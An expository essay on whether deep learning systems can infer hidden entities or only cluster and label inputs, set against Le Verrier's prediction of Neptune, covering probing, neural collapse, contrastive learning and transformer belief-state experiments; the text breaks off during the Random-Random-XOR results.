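# Whether deep learning systems can posit unobservable entities or only cluster and label sensory patterns

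## What counts as adding an unobservable entity

People often explain what they observe by supposing that something exists which they have not observed. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier concluded that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Observers in Berlin then found that planet, Neptune, close to where he had predicted. Researchers disagree about whether deep learning systems, the kind of software behind current image recognisers and chatbots, can do anything similar. Some hold that these systems infer hidden things and use them to predict, while others hold that they only sort recurring patterns in their input and label them. Judging between these views first requires knowing what adding a hidden thing involves, and Neptune is a well-documented case.

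William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, but earlier astronomers had recorded it more than a dozen times, mistaking it for a star. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) describes how astronomers could not fit one orbit to both these older sightings and those made after 1781. The error in the planet's predicted position grew towards 1800, shrank in the 1820s, almost vanished around 1830 and was larger than ever by the 1840s. Astronomers blamed careless old observations, a collision with a comet, a resisting medium and a heavy moon, but the data ruled out each explanation. The remaining possibilities were that gravity worked differently at that distance from the Sun or that there was another planet. Le Verrier trusted Newton's law. In an 1846 memoir quoted in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017), he wrote that the only hypothesis left to try was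 a body acting continuously on Uranus and changing its motion very slowly.

He then worked backwards from effect to cause. He assumed a planet with a certain orbit and mass, calculated how it would disturb Uranus, compared the result with the recorded errors, and adjusted the orbit and mass until the remaining error was as small as he could make it. He finally placed the planet at a longitude of 325°58′ as seen from the Sun. On the night of 23 September 1846, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found it at 326°57′, just under one degree away.

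Astronomers could instead have sorted the recorded positions of Uranus into groups. They already divided them into "ancient" and "modern" observations. A finer grouping might separate the years in which the error grew from the years in which it shrank, and name each group. That would describe the record accurately, and a new sighting could go into the group it most resembled. But the description would not include a planet, so it would give astronomers no place to point a telescope and no reason to expect the error to grow again after 1830.

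### Terms

A system's ontology is the kinds of things, properties and quantities that its predictions are about. An unobservable entity is a thing, property or quantity that never appears in the system's input, so the system can only infer it from that input. To posit such an entity is to add it to the ontology because it helps explain or predict the input. "Posit" also covers inferring a new member of a kind already in the ontology, as astronomers did with Neptune, though introducing a new kind of quantity, as Newton's physics did with mass, is a bigger step. Clustering is grouping inputs by similarity, whether or not the groups are labeled.

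A latent variable is a variable in a model that people infer from measured variables instead of measuring directly. Statisticians use latent variables for the personality traits behind questionnaire answers, for example, and for the hidden states in hidden Markov models of sequences. The variable is part of the model, and the entity is whatever the variable stands for, if anything. A latent variable need not stand for a separate entity, since common clustering methods also treat group membership as a latent variable. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, imagine an agent that can only look at one of two balls, one red and one green, and that uses full probabilistic inference to work out which ball it is looking at. The hidden causes it infers, "ball A" and "ball B", are hardly more than labels for red and green. So the presence of a latent variable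 is not enough to show that a model posits anything.

"Unobservable" in this sense is always relative to a particular system's input. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the same choice by treating the variables that feed directly into an agent's decision as observable for that decision and all others as latent. Neptune, one of the paper's examples, was latent for astronomers until Galle's telescope observation gave him another input. Philosophers of science usually use "unobservable" to mean what humans cannot observe. Bas van Fraassen counts a thing as observable if there are circumstances in which people would observe it were it present to them. By that standard Neptune was always observable, since a traveller close enough would have seen it, but a quark or a wavefunction is not. Conversely, humans cannot sense a magnetic field,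 but its strength is observable for a network that receives magnetometer readings. Whether a system uses the unobservables of science is a separate question from whether they are real, a debate that deep networks have reopened according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

### Networks, objectives and probes

A deep network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers $x_{j-1}$ from the layer before and computes

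$$x_j = \sigma(W_j x_{j-1} + b_j),$$

where $W_j$ and $b_j$ are parameters and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear step, often just replacing negative numbers with zero. The first list is the input, such as the pixels of an image, and the last is the output. The lists in between are the network's activations. Engineers train the network on examples, each an input $x^i$ with a desired output $y^i$, by adjusting all the parameters $\theta$ to lower a score called the training objective. A common one is the average squared error:

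$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert f_\theta(x^i) - y^i \rVert^2.$$

This formula measures only how closely the output matches the target. If the target is the next position of Uranus, no term refers to Neptune. Training may still produce activations that correspond to Neptune if computing them lowers the error, but any other computation that produces the same outputs scores the same on the objective.

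Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, compares two such routes using Tycho Brahe's sixteenth-century observations of Mars. One version of his system fits the planet's longitude and latitude directly as curves over time. It reproduces the recorded positions and the general pattern of the planet's apparent motion, including its backward loops, but it doesn't yield an orbit. The other version first computes positions for Earth and Mars on paths around the Sun, then derives the sky angles from those positions. It gives an eccentricity (the degree to which the orbit departs from a circle) of 0.096, against a modern value of 0.093, and a period of 687.05 days, against about 687. The curve-fitting version doesn't cluster anything, but it doesn't posit anything either, so the charge that networks "only cluster and label" is best read as covering this case as well.

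To find out which route a network has taken, researchers often use a probe, a simple model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews what can go wrong. The probe may have memorised the answers itself. Hewitt and Liang check for this by training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting that score from its score on the real labels. They find that complex probes often do well on both. A probe can also detect information that the network doesn't use. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task, yet a probe could still learn to predict the property from the resulting model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for reading networks, points out that probes also need labelled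 data for each concept, so they cannot discover features nobody has thought of.

### Four cases that the debate runs together

If a camera records a ball rolling behind a screen, a system needs a memory and a rule of motion to expect the ball to come out on the other side. Neptune before September 1846 was a harder case, since the astronomers working on Uranus had no recognised sighting of it. They had to infer from the behaviour of other bodies that there was another one. The mass of a billiard ball does not show in any single picture, even when the ball is in full view. It shows only in how the ball and its neighbours move when they collide. Force is a theoretical quantity that gets its meaning from a law tying it to other quantities, and a better camera would not make it visible.

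Success in one of these cases does not guarantee success in the next. A system could follow the ball behind the screen by storing its last position and speed, without ever inferring that something it had not been shown exists. Someone can also correctly infer that an unseen individual exists but be wrong about its properties, as were Le Verrier and John Couch Adams, who worked on the same problem in Cambridge. Krajnović compares their orbits with the true one, and *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) gives the masses. Distances are in multiples of the distance from Earth to the Sun.

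| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the Sun | 36.15 | 37.25 | 30.11 |
| Period (years) | 217.4 | 227.3 | 164.8 |
| Eccentricity | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Mass (Earths) | about 36 | about 50 | about 17 |

These errors arose because the pull on Uranus depends roughly on the planet's mass divided by the square of its distance, so a heavier planet further out has much the same effect as a lighter one closer in. The data fixed the planet's direction in the sky fairly well but its mass badly. Both men chose a distance using the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets that Neptune turned out not to follow. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a "happy accident". Krajnović thinks that is unfair, and the geometry seems to support him, because Le Verrier's orbit was elongated enough to bring his planet in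 to about 33 astronomical units at the time of the search, close to Neptune's real distance.

Positing a theoretical quantity takes more than inferring a hidden property. A system might learn from collisions which balls are heavier, and predict the next collision well, without containing anything that plays the role of force. Le Verrier missed a needed change to the law of gravity when he proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, which was also irregular. An amateur reported seeing Vulcan in 1859, but nobody saw it again. As Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo (2024) note in *The Discovery of Neptune Revisited*, the explanation had to wait for general relativity. The four cases also don't form a hierarchy in which the more advanced abilities include the simpler ones. A program could estimate masses from collisions in plain view and still lose track of a ball when it passed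 behind a screen.

### Five tests

Five questions help to tell a posited entity from a label.

1. Can the same input go with different values of the latent? Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya consider a network that seems to infer a person's age from a photograph but may have learned to detect wrinkles and long ear lobes. Paint wrinkles on a young face and it outputs "old". In one sense it has made no mistake, because the wrinkles are there. If what is visible fixes the value every time, the variable is a name for something visible. The recorded pull on Uranus, by contrast, was compatible with many combinations of mass and distance. The test needs some care with networks that have no memory, since their activations depend on the current input and nothing else. There one has to ask whether the network spreads its bets over several values when the input leaves the matter open.

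2. Does the latent persist over time? People who take some white grains for salt expect a salty taste before they try any, and they can discover that they were wrong. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya simulate a small circuit along these lines, in which a unit for "salt" keeps itself active and separate error units respond when an expected sensation fails to arrive. Holding a value in memory is only part of it, though. The ball keeps moving behind the screen, so a useful latent has to change while no input about it comes in.

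3. Does it serve tasks it was not trained for? Le Verrier fitted his planet to errors in the longitude of Uranus. The British Astronomer Royal, George Airy, had found in 1838 that its distance from the Sun was off as well, and he asked whether the new planet would explain that too. Le Verrier answered at once. Adams, whom Airy had asked the same thing months earlier, did not reply.

4. Does it give right answers under intervention, that is, when someone changes one part of a system from outside? Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports, until the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". A system that has only learned to repeat the reading will go on answering "no wind". One that treats wind as something behind the reading will fall back on the other measurements. Interventions on a model are possible even where nobody can touch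 the real thing: Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo simulate Uranus with and without Neptune, running time back from 2024 to 1800, and subtract one path from the other. With a network, researchers can alter the activations that a probe has picked out and see whether the predictions change as they should. This is the usual way to close the gap between what a probe can read and what the network uses.

5. Did the learner add the entity, or did its designer supply a place for it? Such a place is a slot. Freeborn built the elliptical orbit into the more successful of his two Mars systems, and training only had to find its dimensions. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) describes networks that pass messages between simulated bodies. Researchers can read those messages as forces, but the designers had put the message channels there before training began. *BabyTheorist* (2026),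 a benchmark for learning the rules of a small world by observation, accordingly separates models whose design includes an explicit latent from models that have to manage without one. The answer is often a matter of degree, and it was for Le Verrier. Newton's equation for the motion of a planet is a sum over all the other bodies, so the theory had room for one more before he started. His part was to decide that there was one, and to work out where.

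## The case that networks only cluster and label

Tsimenidis (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, denies that a deep network could do what Le Verrier did. He calls the missing ability "ontological inference", which means inferring from sensory input that something the senses cannot detect exists. In his example, an apple falls on a robot's head. The robot may register that unsupported objects regularly move towards the ground, but it will never infer that something is pulling them there. He also cites atoms and electrons, which people infer from other observations.

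The paper is a single-author preprint about the networks of its day, and this claim is asserted more than argued. Some of its description was already out of date. Tsimenidis writes that every word of a sentence carries equal weight in a network, but the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, dates from 2017 and computes different weights for different words. Tsimenidis also claims that ontological inference cannot be formulated mathematically. That is hard to reconcile with Le Verrier, who located his planet by minimising an error, or with the Apperception Engine, a program that searches for explicit theories and can include unobserved objects in them. The apple is also a slightly unfair test, because one falling apple would not have led a person to gravity either. Positing Newton's force was justified because it also accounted for the Moon and the planets.

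His remarks on what engineers use networks for are easier to defend. Engineers mostly use them to assign inputs to classes, and they look for tasks that fit this form. Other writers have argued more carefully that such a system only labels its inputs.

### Curve fitting

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award largely for his work on probabilistic reasoning, said in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) that all of deep learning's achievements amount to fitting a curve to data. He meant that a network learns which things go together without learning which of them produces the other. A falling barometer and an approaching storm go together, for example, but pushing the needle down does not bring a storm. In the notation Pearl uses for this,

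$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low reading}) > P(\text{storm}), \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low reading})) = P(\text{storm}),$$

where $do$ means that someone has set the reading by hand. A long record of readings and weather fixes the first probability. It does not fix the second, because the same record could have come from a world in which the needle drives the weather. Axios' *AI pioneer proposes new roadmap to intelligent machines* gives Pearl's own illustration, a program that watches a rooster crow before every sunrise and concludes that the crowing makes the sun rise.

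Pearl (2021), in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, contrasts fitting data with interpreting them, by which he means using data to learn about the processes that generate them. Neptune was part of the process that produced the observed positions of Uranus, and a curve through those positions, however good, only summarizes them. Pearl criticizes data fitting as a method but does not think machines are limited to it. He told Quanta Magazine that he expects people to program models of reality into machines first, and machines later to postulate and test their own models, much as astronomers moved from epicycles to ellipses.

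Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, makes a related argument in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018). He thinks deep learning is very good at classifying sights and sounds but lacks ways of representing causal relations, such as the one between a disease and its symptoms. He cites work by Michael Alcorn, Anh Nguyen and colleagues, who tested standard image networks on familiar objects in unusual positions. The networks mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplow. Marcus concludes that such networks have trouble distinguishing a thing's own properties from what often accompanies it, such as the snow around a snowplow.

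He also wants variables in the algebraic sense, like the $x$ in $x = y + 2$, which can take any value. Such variables matter for positing hidden entities because Le Verrier could write down the mass and distance of his planet as unknowns before he had a value for either. The school bus example is weaker evidence, because it shows only that some image classifiers relied on association in a case where it misled them, not what other training would produce.

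### Similarity amalgams

Lopes (2023) goes further in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, with a philosophical objection that convolutional networks do not represent objects at all, seen or unseen. These networks scan a picture with small filters and record where each pattern occurs. A pooling step then replaces neighbouring results with a summary, such as the largest of them, so the exact position of a pattern is lost. Lopes accepts Cameron Buckner's suggestion in *Empiricism without Magic* that pooling performs the "leaving out" by which John Locke and other empiricist philosophers explained general ideas. On their theory, someone who sees a red square, a red triangle and a green triangle can get the idea of red by ignoring shape, and the idea of a triangle by ignoring colour.

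Lopes then uses an argument from Edmund Husserl against the theory. The red triangle resembles the red square in one respect and the green triangle in another. What makes these two respects different? If the answer is that each pair resembles some earlier examples, the same question arises about those examples, and so on without end. If the answer is that one pair shares redness, it relies on the idea the theory was meant to explain. More layers do not help, because they only add similarities between similarities.

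The other half of the argument comes from W. V. Quine, who held that there is "no entity without identity". To represent an object, a system must be able to distinguish seeing the same one again from seeing a second one. Quine thought this required words such as "same", "not" and "every", along with plurals and pronouns. Lopes argues that a convolutional network without these resources reaches only "similarity amalgams", which he equates with Quine's "half-entities". In an example he borrows from Marcus and Davis, a network recognises pictures of the baseball player Derek Jeter very accurately because it has learned a category of similar pictures, but it does not represent Jeter as an individual. Lopes proposes keeping networks for learning resemblances and adding a symbolic "language of thought" for concepts.

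The regress seems less damaging to a trained network than to Locke's theory. Training fixes a classifier's weights, so it identifies red by the same computation every time, without referring back to earlier resemblances. Lopes could answer that whoever wrote the labels "red" and "triangle" supplied the two respects of resemblance from outside, and that would be fair for a network that learns from labels. He also allows that theorists could cite the networks' success as a reason to accept the regress and drop the demand for exact identity.

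The point about sameness is harder to answer. Two billiard balls of the same make look the same, so resemblance alone cannot show whether the ball that rolls out from behind a screen is the one that rolled in.

### Nothing hidden to be wrong about

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya generalize from their example of a network that detects wrinkles instead of age. They argue that a feed-forward network, in which signals run only from input to output, is a function that responds to patterns in its current input. A pattern is either present in that input or absent, so on their view the network has nothing hidden that it could be mistaken about.

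The argument depends on their view of what it takes to represent something. They argue that an internal state represents a thing only if the state can also occur when the thing is absent, and only if the system itself could discover that error, as a person does who mistakes a piece of rope for a snake and then looks again. They reject the simpler theory that a state represents its cause as long as it also triggers a response to that cause. Their counterexample is a row of dominoes. The fall of the second tile is a reliable sign that the first has fallen, and it knocks down the third. But it does not represent the first tile to the third, because whatever effect the first tile had is already contained in the fall of the second.

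Many philosophers would reject that last requirement. They say a state can be wrong by the standard of what evolution or training selected it to do. A frog's fly-detecting cell is wrong when black dots on a screen set it off. Likewise, a network trained to estimate ages is wrong when it gives too high an age for a young face with painted wrinkles. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya reply that the history of selection lies outside the system and plays no part in how it works now.

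The disagreement is about what counts as a mistake, so it may not matter much here. Someone who agrees that the network got the age wrong can still accept that its only evidence was the wrinkles, and that no part of it stood for an age that the wrinkles might misrepresent.

### How a classifier comes to cluster

The mathematics of training gives this family of arguments some support. A standard clustering method, k-means, takes a set of points $x_i$ and a chosen number of groups $K$, and looks for the groups $C_k$ that minimise

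$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{x_i \in C_k} \lVert x_i - \mu_k \rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average of the points in group $k$. The program starts from guessed centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, recomputes the averages and repeats until the groups stop changing. Every centre is an average of inputs. If astronomers had run k-means on the recorded positions of Uranus, the centres would have been more positions of Uranus.

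An image classifier does a good deal more work before it sorts anything. Its layers turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, the last-layer features. For each class $c$ it then computes a score $z_c = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$ from trained parameters $w_c$ and $b_c$, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}}}.$$

Training lowers $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

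Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, looked at what happens when engineers keep training after the network already gets nearly every training image right, which is common practice. They trained 480 models of three designs on seven image collections, with equally many images per class. As training continued, the features of each class drew together towards a single point, the class average. The averages, measured from the average of all the images, approached equal lengths and spread as far apart as they could. With $C$ classes the cosine of the angle between any two of them tends to $-1/(C-1)$, which is $-1/9$ for ten classes. The weights $w_c$ lined up with the averages, and the network's decision rule approached a simpler one:

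$$\arg\max_{c}\,(w_c \cdot h + b_c) \;\rightarrow\; \arg\min_{c}\,\lVert h - \mu_c \rVert.$$

The network picks the class whose average is nearest, which is the assignment step of k-means. Papyan and colleagues call the whole pattern neural collapse. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) reports that later work has proved the pattern optimal for standard supervised objectives and found it under a range of training procedures.

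If the collapse were complete, every training photo of a dog would have the same last-layer features, so no probe of that layer could distinguish a heavy dog from a light one. But Papyan and colleagues measured only the last layer, and earlier layers may contain much more information. Also, unlike k-means, which has to find its groups, the classifier is given them as labels and learns a feature space in which each group is tightly clustered.

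Contrastive learning does without the labels. Engineers crop, blur or recolour a photo to make several versions of it, then train a network to give versions of the same photo similar features and versions of different photos dissimilar ones. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, treat all possible versions as points in a graph, with a link between two points if one photo could yield both. Two very different French bulldogs may have no direct link, but a chain of intermediate bulldogs often joins them, while links between dogs and cats are rare. The training objective is

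$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big],$$

where $f$ is the network, $x$ and $x^+$ are versions of the same photo, and $x$ and $x^-$ are independent random draws. The first term rewards agreement between linked versions, and the second penalises overlap between unrelated ones. HaoChen and colleagues prove that the best solution matches, up to a linear transformation, the features that spectral clustering would compute from the graph. Spectral clustering gives each point coordinates that keep linked points close together, which makes loosely connected parts of the graph easy to separate.

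Engineers seldom use that particular objective. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering On Similarity Graph*, proved a similar result for SimCLR, a widely used method. They show that training it is equivalent to minimising

$$\operatorname{tr}(Z^\top L(\pi) Z) + \log R(Z),$$

where the rows $Z_i$ of $Z$ are the features of each item, $\pi_{ij}$ is the probability that items $i$ and $j$ form a pair, and $L(\pi)$ is a matrix built from those probabilities. By an identity that *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) sets out, the first term equals

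$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\,\lVert Z_i - Z_j \rVert^2,$$

so a linked pair costs more the further apart its features lie. The second term stops all the features from falling onto one point. Tan and colleagues extend the result to CLIP, a system trained on images paired with text, where the links run between pictures and their texts.

The theorem applies to all the items at once, whereas engineers train on batches. The procedure it describes produces only coordinates, and a later step divides the items into groups. A bigger limitation is that a network can learn to track something hidden even when its objective amounts to clustering. If linked inputs share a hidden cause, putting them close together can arrange them by that cause. HaoChen and colleagues cite a proof by Zimmermann and colleagues that contrastive learning recovers the latent variable behind the data when the data come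 from one specific kind of process.

The graph also provides an answer to Husserl's question about respects, but perhaps not one that helps the network's defenders. By choosing to crop and recolour the photos, the engineers decided that framing and colour should count for less.

### Empiricists and nativists

The debate over deep learning continues an older one between empiricists, who hold that knowledge derives from sensory experience, and nativists, who hold that minds also need built-in knowledge of how the world is structured. Unobservable entities pose a problem for empiricists. If all simple ideas copy sensory impressions, as David Hume held, then people must build their idea of an electron from ideas of things they have sensed.

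Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, quotes a formula in which Marcus sums up the choice:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e),$$

where $a$ stands for algorithms, $r$ for representational formats, $k$ for innate knowledge and $e$ for experience. Marcus says that an empiricist in Locke's tradition would set $k$ and $r$ to zero, keep $a$ extremely small and leave the rest to experience. Buckner thinks this describes hardly anyone. A mind with no structure would learn nothing from any amount of experience, and Quine pointed out that even the strictest behaviourists assumed plenty of innate mechanisms. What divides the two sides, in Buckner's view, is whether the built-in parts are specific to particular subjects or serve for learning in general. He favours general ones, and Brain Inspired's *BI 142 Cameron Buckner* describes his proposal to combine several such faculties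 in one system.

Buckner's defence of abstraction in networks starts from a puzzle in Locke, who wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed the idea. He and Hume proposed that people reason with particular triangles that stand in for the rest, but Hume could attribute the choice of suitable triangles only to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". Buckner argues that convolutional networks supply the missing mechanism. Layer by layer, they convert an image into formats that tolerate more "nuisance variation", meaning differences that don't matter to the category, such as the position or rotation of a chair. He calls this transformational abstraction, and he thinks it can also explain how to get from a category back to a suitable example.

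This is a good reply to the charge that networks only match surface patterns, since two photos of chairs may have very little in common pixel by pixel. But it does not answer Tsimenidis's apple example, because a network that recognises chairs from every angle has gone from particular visible things to a category of visible things. Buckner says explicitly that he is explaining one component of intelligence, the forming of categories, and that he leaves aside concepts in the stricter logical sense that Lopes requires.

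Philosophers of science also disagree about whether a trained network represents the phenomenon it predicts. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) describes sceptics who say that a network's structure cannot support inferences about that phenomenon. It contrasts them with Sullivan, who compares networks to highly idealised toy models and holds that scientific representation depends on how people interpret a model in context. On that account, a network might help scientists reason about a hidden entity even if the scientists posited it themselves.

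### From single pictures to sequences

The case is strong for a classifier of single images. Its training objective is a sum of one term per image, so the order of the images doesn't affect the total. Tracking a cause from one image to the next therefore doesn't reduce the loss, and a feed-forward classifier has nowhere to store the information it would need to do this. Some labels name hidden things, such as the disease behind a medical scan, but a doctor has already posited the disease, and the network only has to find visible signs of it. This doesn't prove that a classifier can't represent more than visible patterns, but its training gives no particular reason to expect that it does.

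The clustering view needs a separate argument for networks that predict sequences. Suppose a network is given two videos and has to predict the next frame of each. Both have reached the same frame, a screen with no ball in view, but in one of them a ball rolled behind the screen a moment ago. A system that groups inputs by the current frame must make the same prediction for both. Defenders of the clustering view therefore have to say that the network groups whole histories, and that the useful groups are those whose members have the same expected future. Such a group already functions partly as a hidden state, because it separates situations that look alike at the moment. The argument for belief states in transformers starts from this point. To call the groups mere labels, a critic would have to show that they fail in some further way, for instance that they don't carry over to new tasks,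 which researchers have tested with networks trained on planetary orbits.

Neural collapse does not automatically carry over to sequence prediction either. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists conditions for it, including that very similar features should belong to the same class and that training should continue past zero error. Text generally meets neither condition, because many different words can follow a context such as "The weather today is", and a network that predicts the next word cannot get them all right.

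The argument that a feed-forward network has nothing hidden to be wrong about is also incomplete. A transformer passes signals in one direction at each step, but it can use earlier inputs at the next step. Its activations can therefore depend on a ball that has gone out of view, and the next frame can differ from its prediction. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya would presumably ask whether the network registers the mismatch as its own error. Researchers could investigate this by comparing its activations after expected and unexpected frames.

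Pearl's objection needs the least adjustment because it doesn't rest on clustering. In the Quanta Magazine interview, he lists predicting how an object will evolve as one of the things machine learning does without any concern for intervention. A network trained on a century of barometer readings could forecast storms well and still predict rain when someone pushes the needle down. But the objection depends on the training data. If the records include days when someone pushed the needle, and show that this happened, the network scores better if it tells those days apart from the others.

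## The case that prediction forces a network to represent hidden states

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in large amounts of text. In a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued that a system that does this well has to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He granted that the task is statistical, but argued that to compress the statistics of what people write, a network has to work out what about people produces those statistics, including their thoughts and feelings. A reader never sees these directly, so a good enough language model would have to infer them.

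This argument is an intuition, and it depends heavily on what predicting "well" means. Freeborn's curve-fitting system predicted the positions of Mars quite well without representing an orbit. But there is a mathematical version of the argument for token sources that are simple enough to write down.

### Hidden Markov models and the belief update

A hidden Markov model generates sequences of tokens. It is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a token and either moves to another state or stays where it is, with fixed probabilities. An observer sees only the tokens. Each token $x$ has a matrix whose entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the model, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and goes to state $j$.

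An observer who knows these matrices can keep a belief state $\eta$, a row of numbers giving the probability of each hidden state. When token $x$ arrives, the observer multiplies the old belief by the matrix for $x$ and divides by the sum of the result:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This is Bayes' rule, and the denominator is the probability that the observer gave to $x$ before seeing it.

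Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate the update with a process they call Zero-One-Random. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and starts again. It has three hidden states: $S_0$ (about to emit the 0), $S_1$ (about to emit the 1) and $S_R$ (about to emit the random bit). In that order, the matrices are

$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

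Suppose the observer starts with no idea where in the cycle the machine is, so $\eta = (\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. A 1 arrives. Multiplying by $T^{(1)}$ gives $(\tfrac16, 0, \tfrac13)$, and dividing by the sum gives $(\tfrac13, 0, \tfrac23)$. If another 1 arrives, the result is $(\tfrac13, 0, 0)$, which becomes $(1, 0, 0)$. Two 1s in a row can only be the fixed 1 followed by a random 1, so the next token must be 0. The same calculation for other short sequences gives:

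| Tokens seen | Belief in $S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$ | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The sequences "11" and "01" end in the same token, but the first makes the next token certain and the second leaves it even.

This example alone gives the argument little support. The last three tokens of Zero-One-Random always determine the hidden state, so a small lookup table would predict as well as any model could.

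### Why one token requires the whole future

Three rows of the table give even odds for the next token and differ only in what comes later. Training only on next-token errors still pushes a network to distinguish these rows, because each later token eventually becomes the next token. If the network has discarded the difference between "01" and "10", its prediction one step later will be worse.

Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the physics of chaotic systems, makes this exact. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) traces it to a definition from 1989, under which two histories $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

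$$h \sim h' \iff P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h').$$

The resulting classes of histories are the process's causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that, under some restrictions on the process, these classes are the unique simplest summary of the past that predicts as well as the whole past. Belief states correspond one-to-one to such minimal predictive states unless the hidden Markov model contains redundancy, as *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes in extending the theory to agents that exchange signals.

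A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores everything it retains in a single internal state. If it predicts each next token as well as possible, that state must distinguish any two histories that give different probabilities for future tokens.

A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens at every step, so it is not bound in the same way and could recompute what it needs. Shai and colleagues acknowledge this, but hypothesize that a transformer's activations, taken across all its layers, will also contain the full belief state. They tested this with experiments.

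### Mess3

Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 and switches to each of the others with probability 0.05. The token matches the new state 85% of the time and is otherwise one of the other two. No sequence of tokens, however long, determines the state with certainty. After "BB", the correct probability for the state that favours B is 97%. After "AB", it is only 59%, and the state that favours A still has a probability of 36%.

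A point in a triangle can represent three probabilities that sum to one, with each corner meaning that one possibility is certain. Plotted this way, the beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. It repeats because each new token maps the whole pattern onto a smaller, distorted copy inside the original.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences. It had four layers, read at most ten tokens and had 64 activations per token in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The training data contained only tokens. Afterwards they recorded the activations $a$ for every input, calculated the correct belief $b$ with the update formula, and fitted a linear map

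$$b \approx W a + c$$

by minimising the squared error. They then plotted where the map sent each activation, and the fractal appeared in the triangle.

A map from 64 numbers to three might find a pattern by luck. To check for this, they fitted the map on 20% of the data and applied it to the other 80%. The fractal still appeared, with about the same error. They also shuffled the fractal's points among the sequences and refitted the map. It then sent everything to the middle of the triangle, as expected when there is no relationship to find. This control is similar to Hewitt and Liang's random labels. The fractal also sharpened during training as the network's predictions improved.

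These controls address problems with the probe, but not a weakness in the Mess3 process itself. Each belief in Mess3 implies different odds for the next token, so a network that represented only those odds, which are what it is trained to predict, could produce the same probe results.

### Random-Random-XOR

The second process was chosen with this in mind. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Any two tokens are uncorrelated, so an observer has to consider at least three together to find the pattern. The process has five hidden states, but an observer working out where it is in its cycle can pass through 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next token.

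After training a transformer on this process and fitting the linear map, Shai and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of belief states in the network's representation. They compared these distances with those between the correct beliefs and those between the next-token probabilities. The distances between beliefs accounted for nearly all the variation ($R^2 = 0.95$), and the distances between next-token probabilities for much less ($R^2 = 0.31$). So the network had kept distinctions that did not affect its next-token prediction. This is the best evidence in the paper, because a network that represented only its next-token predictions would not produce this result.

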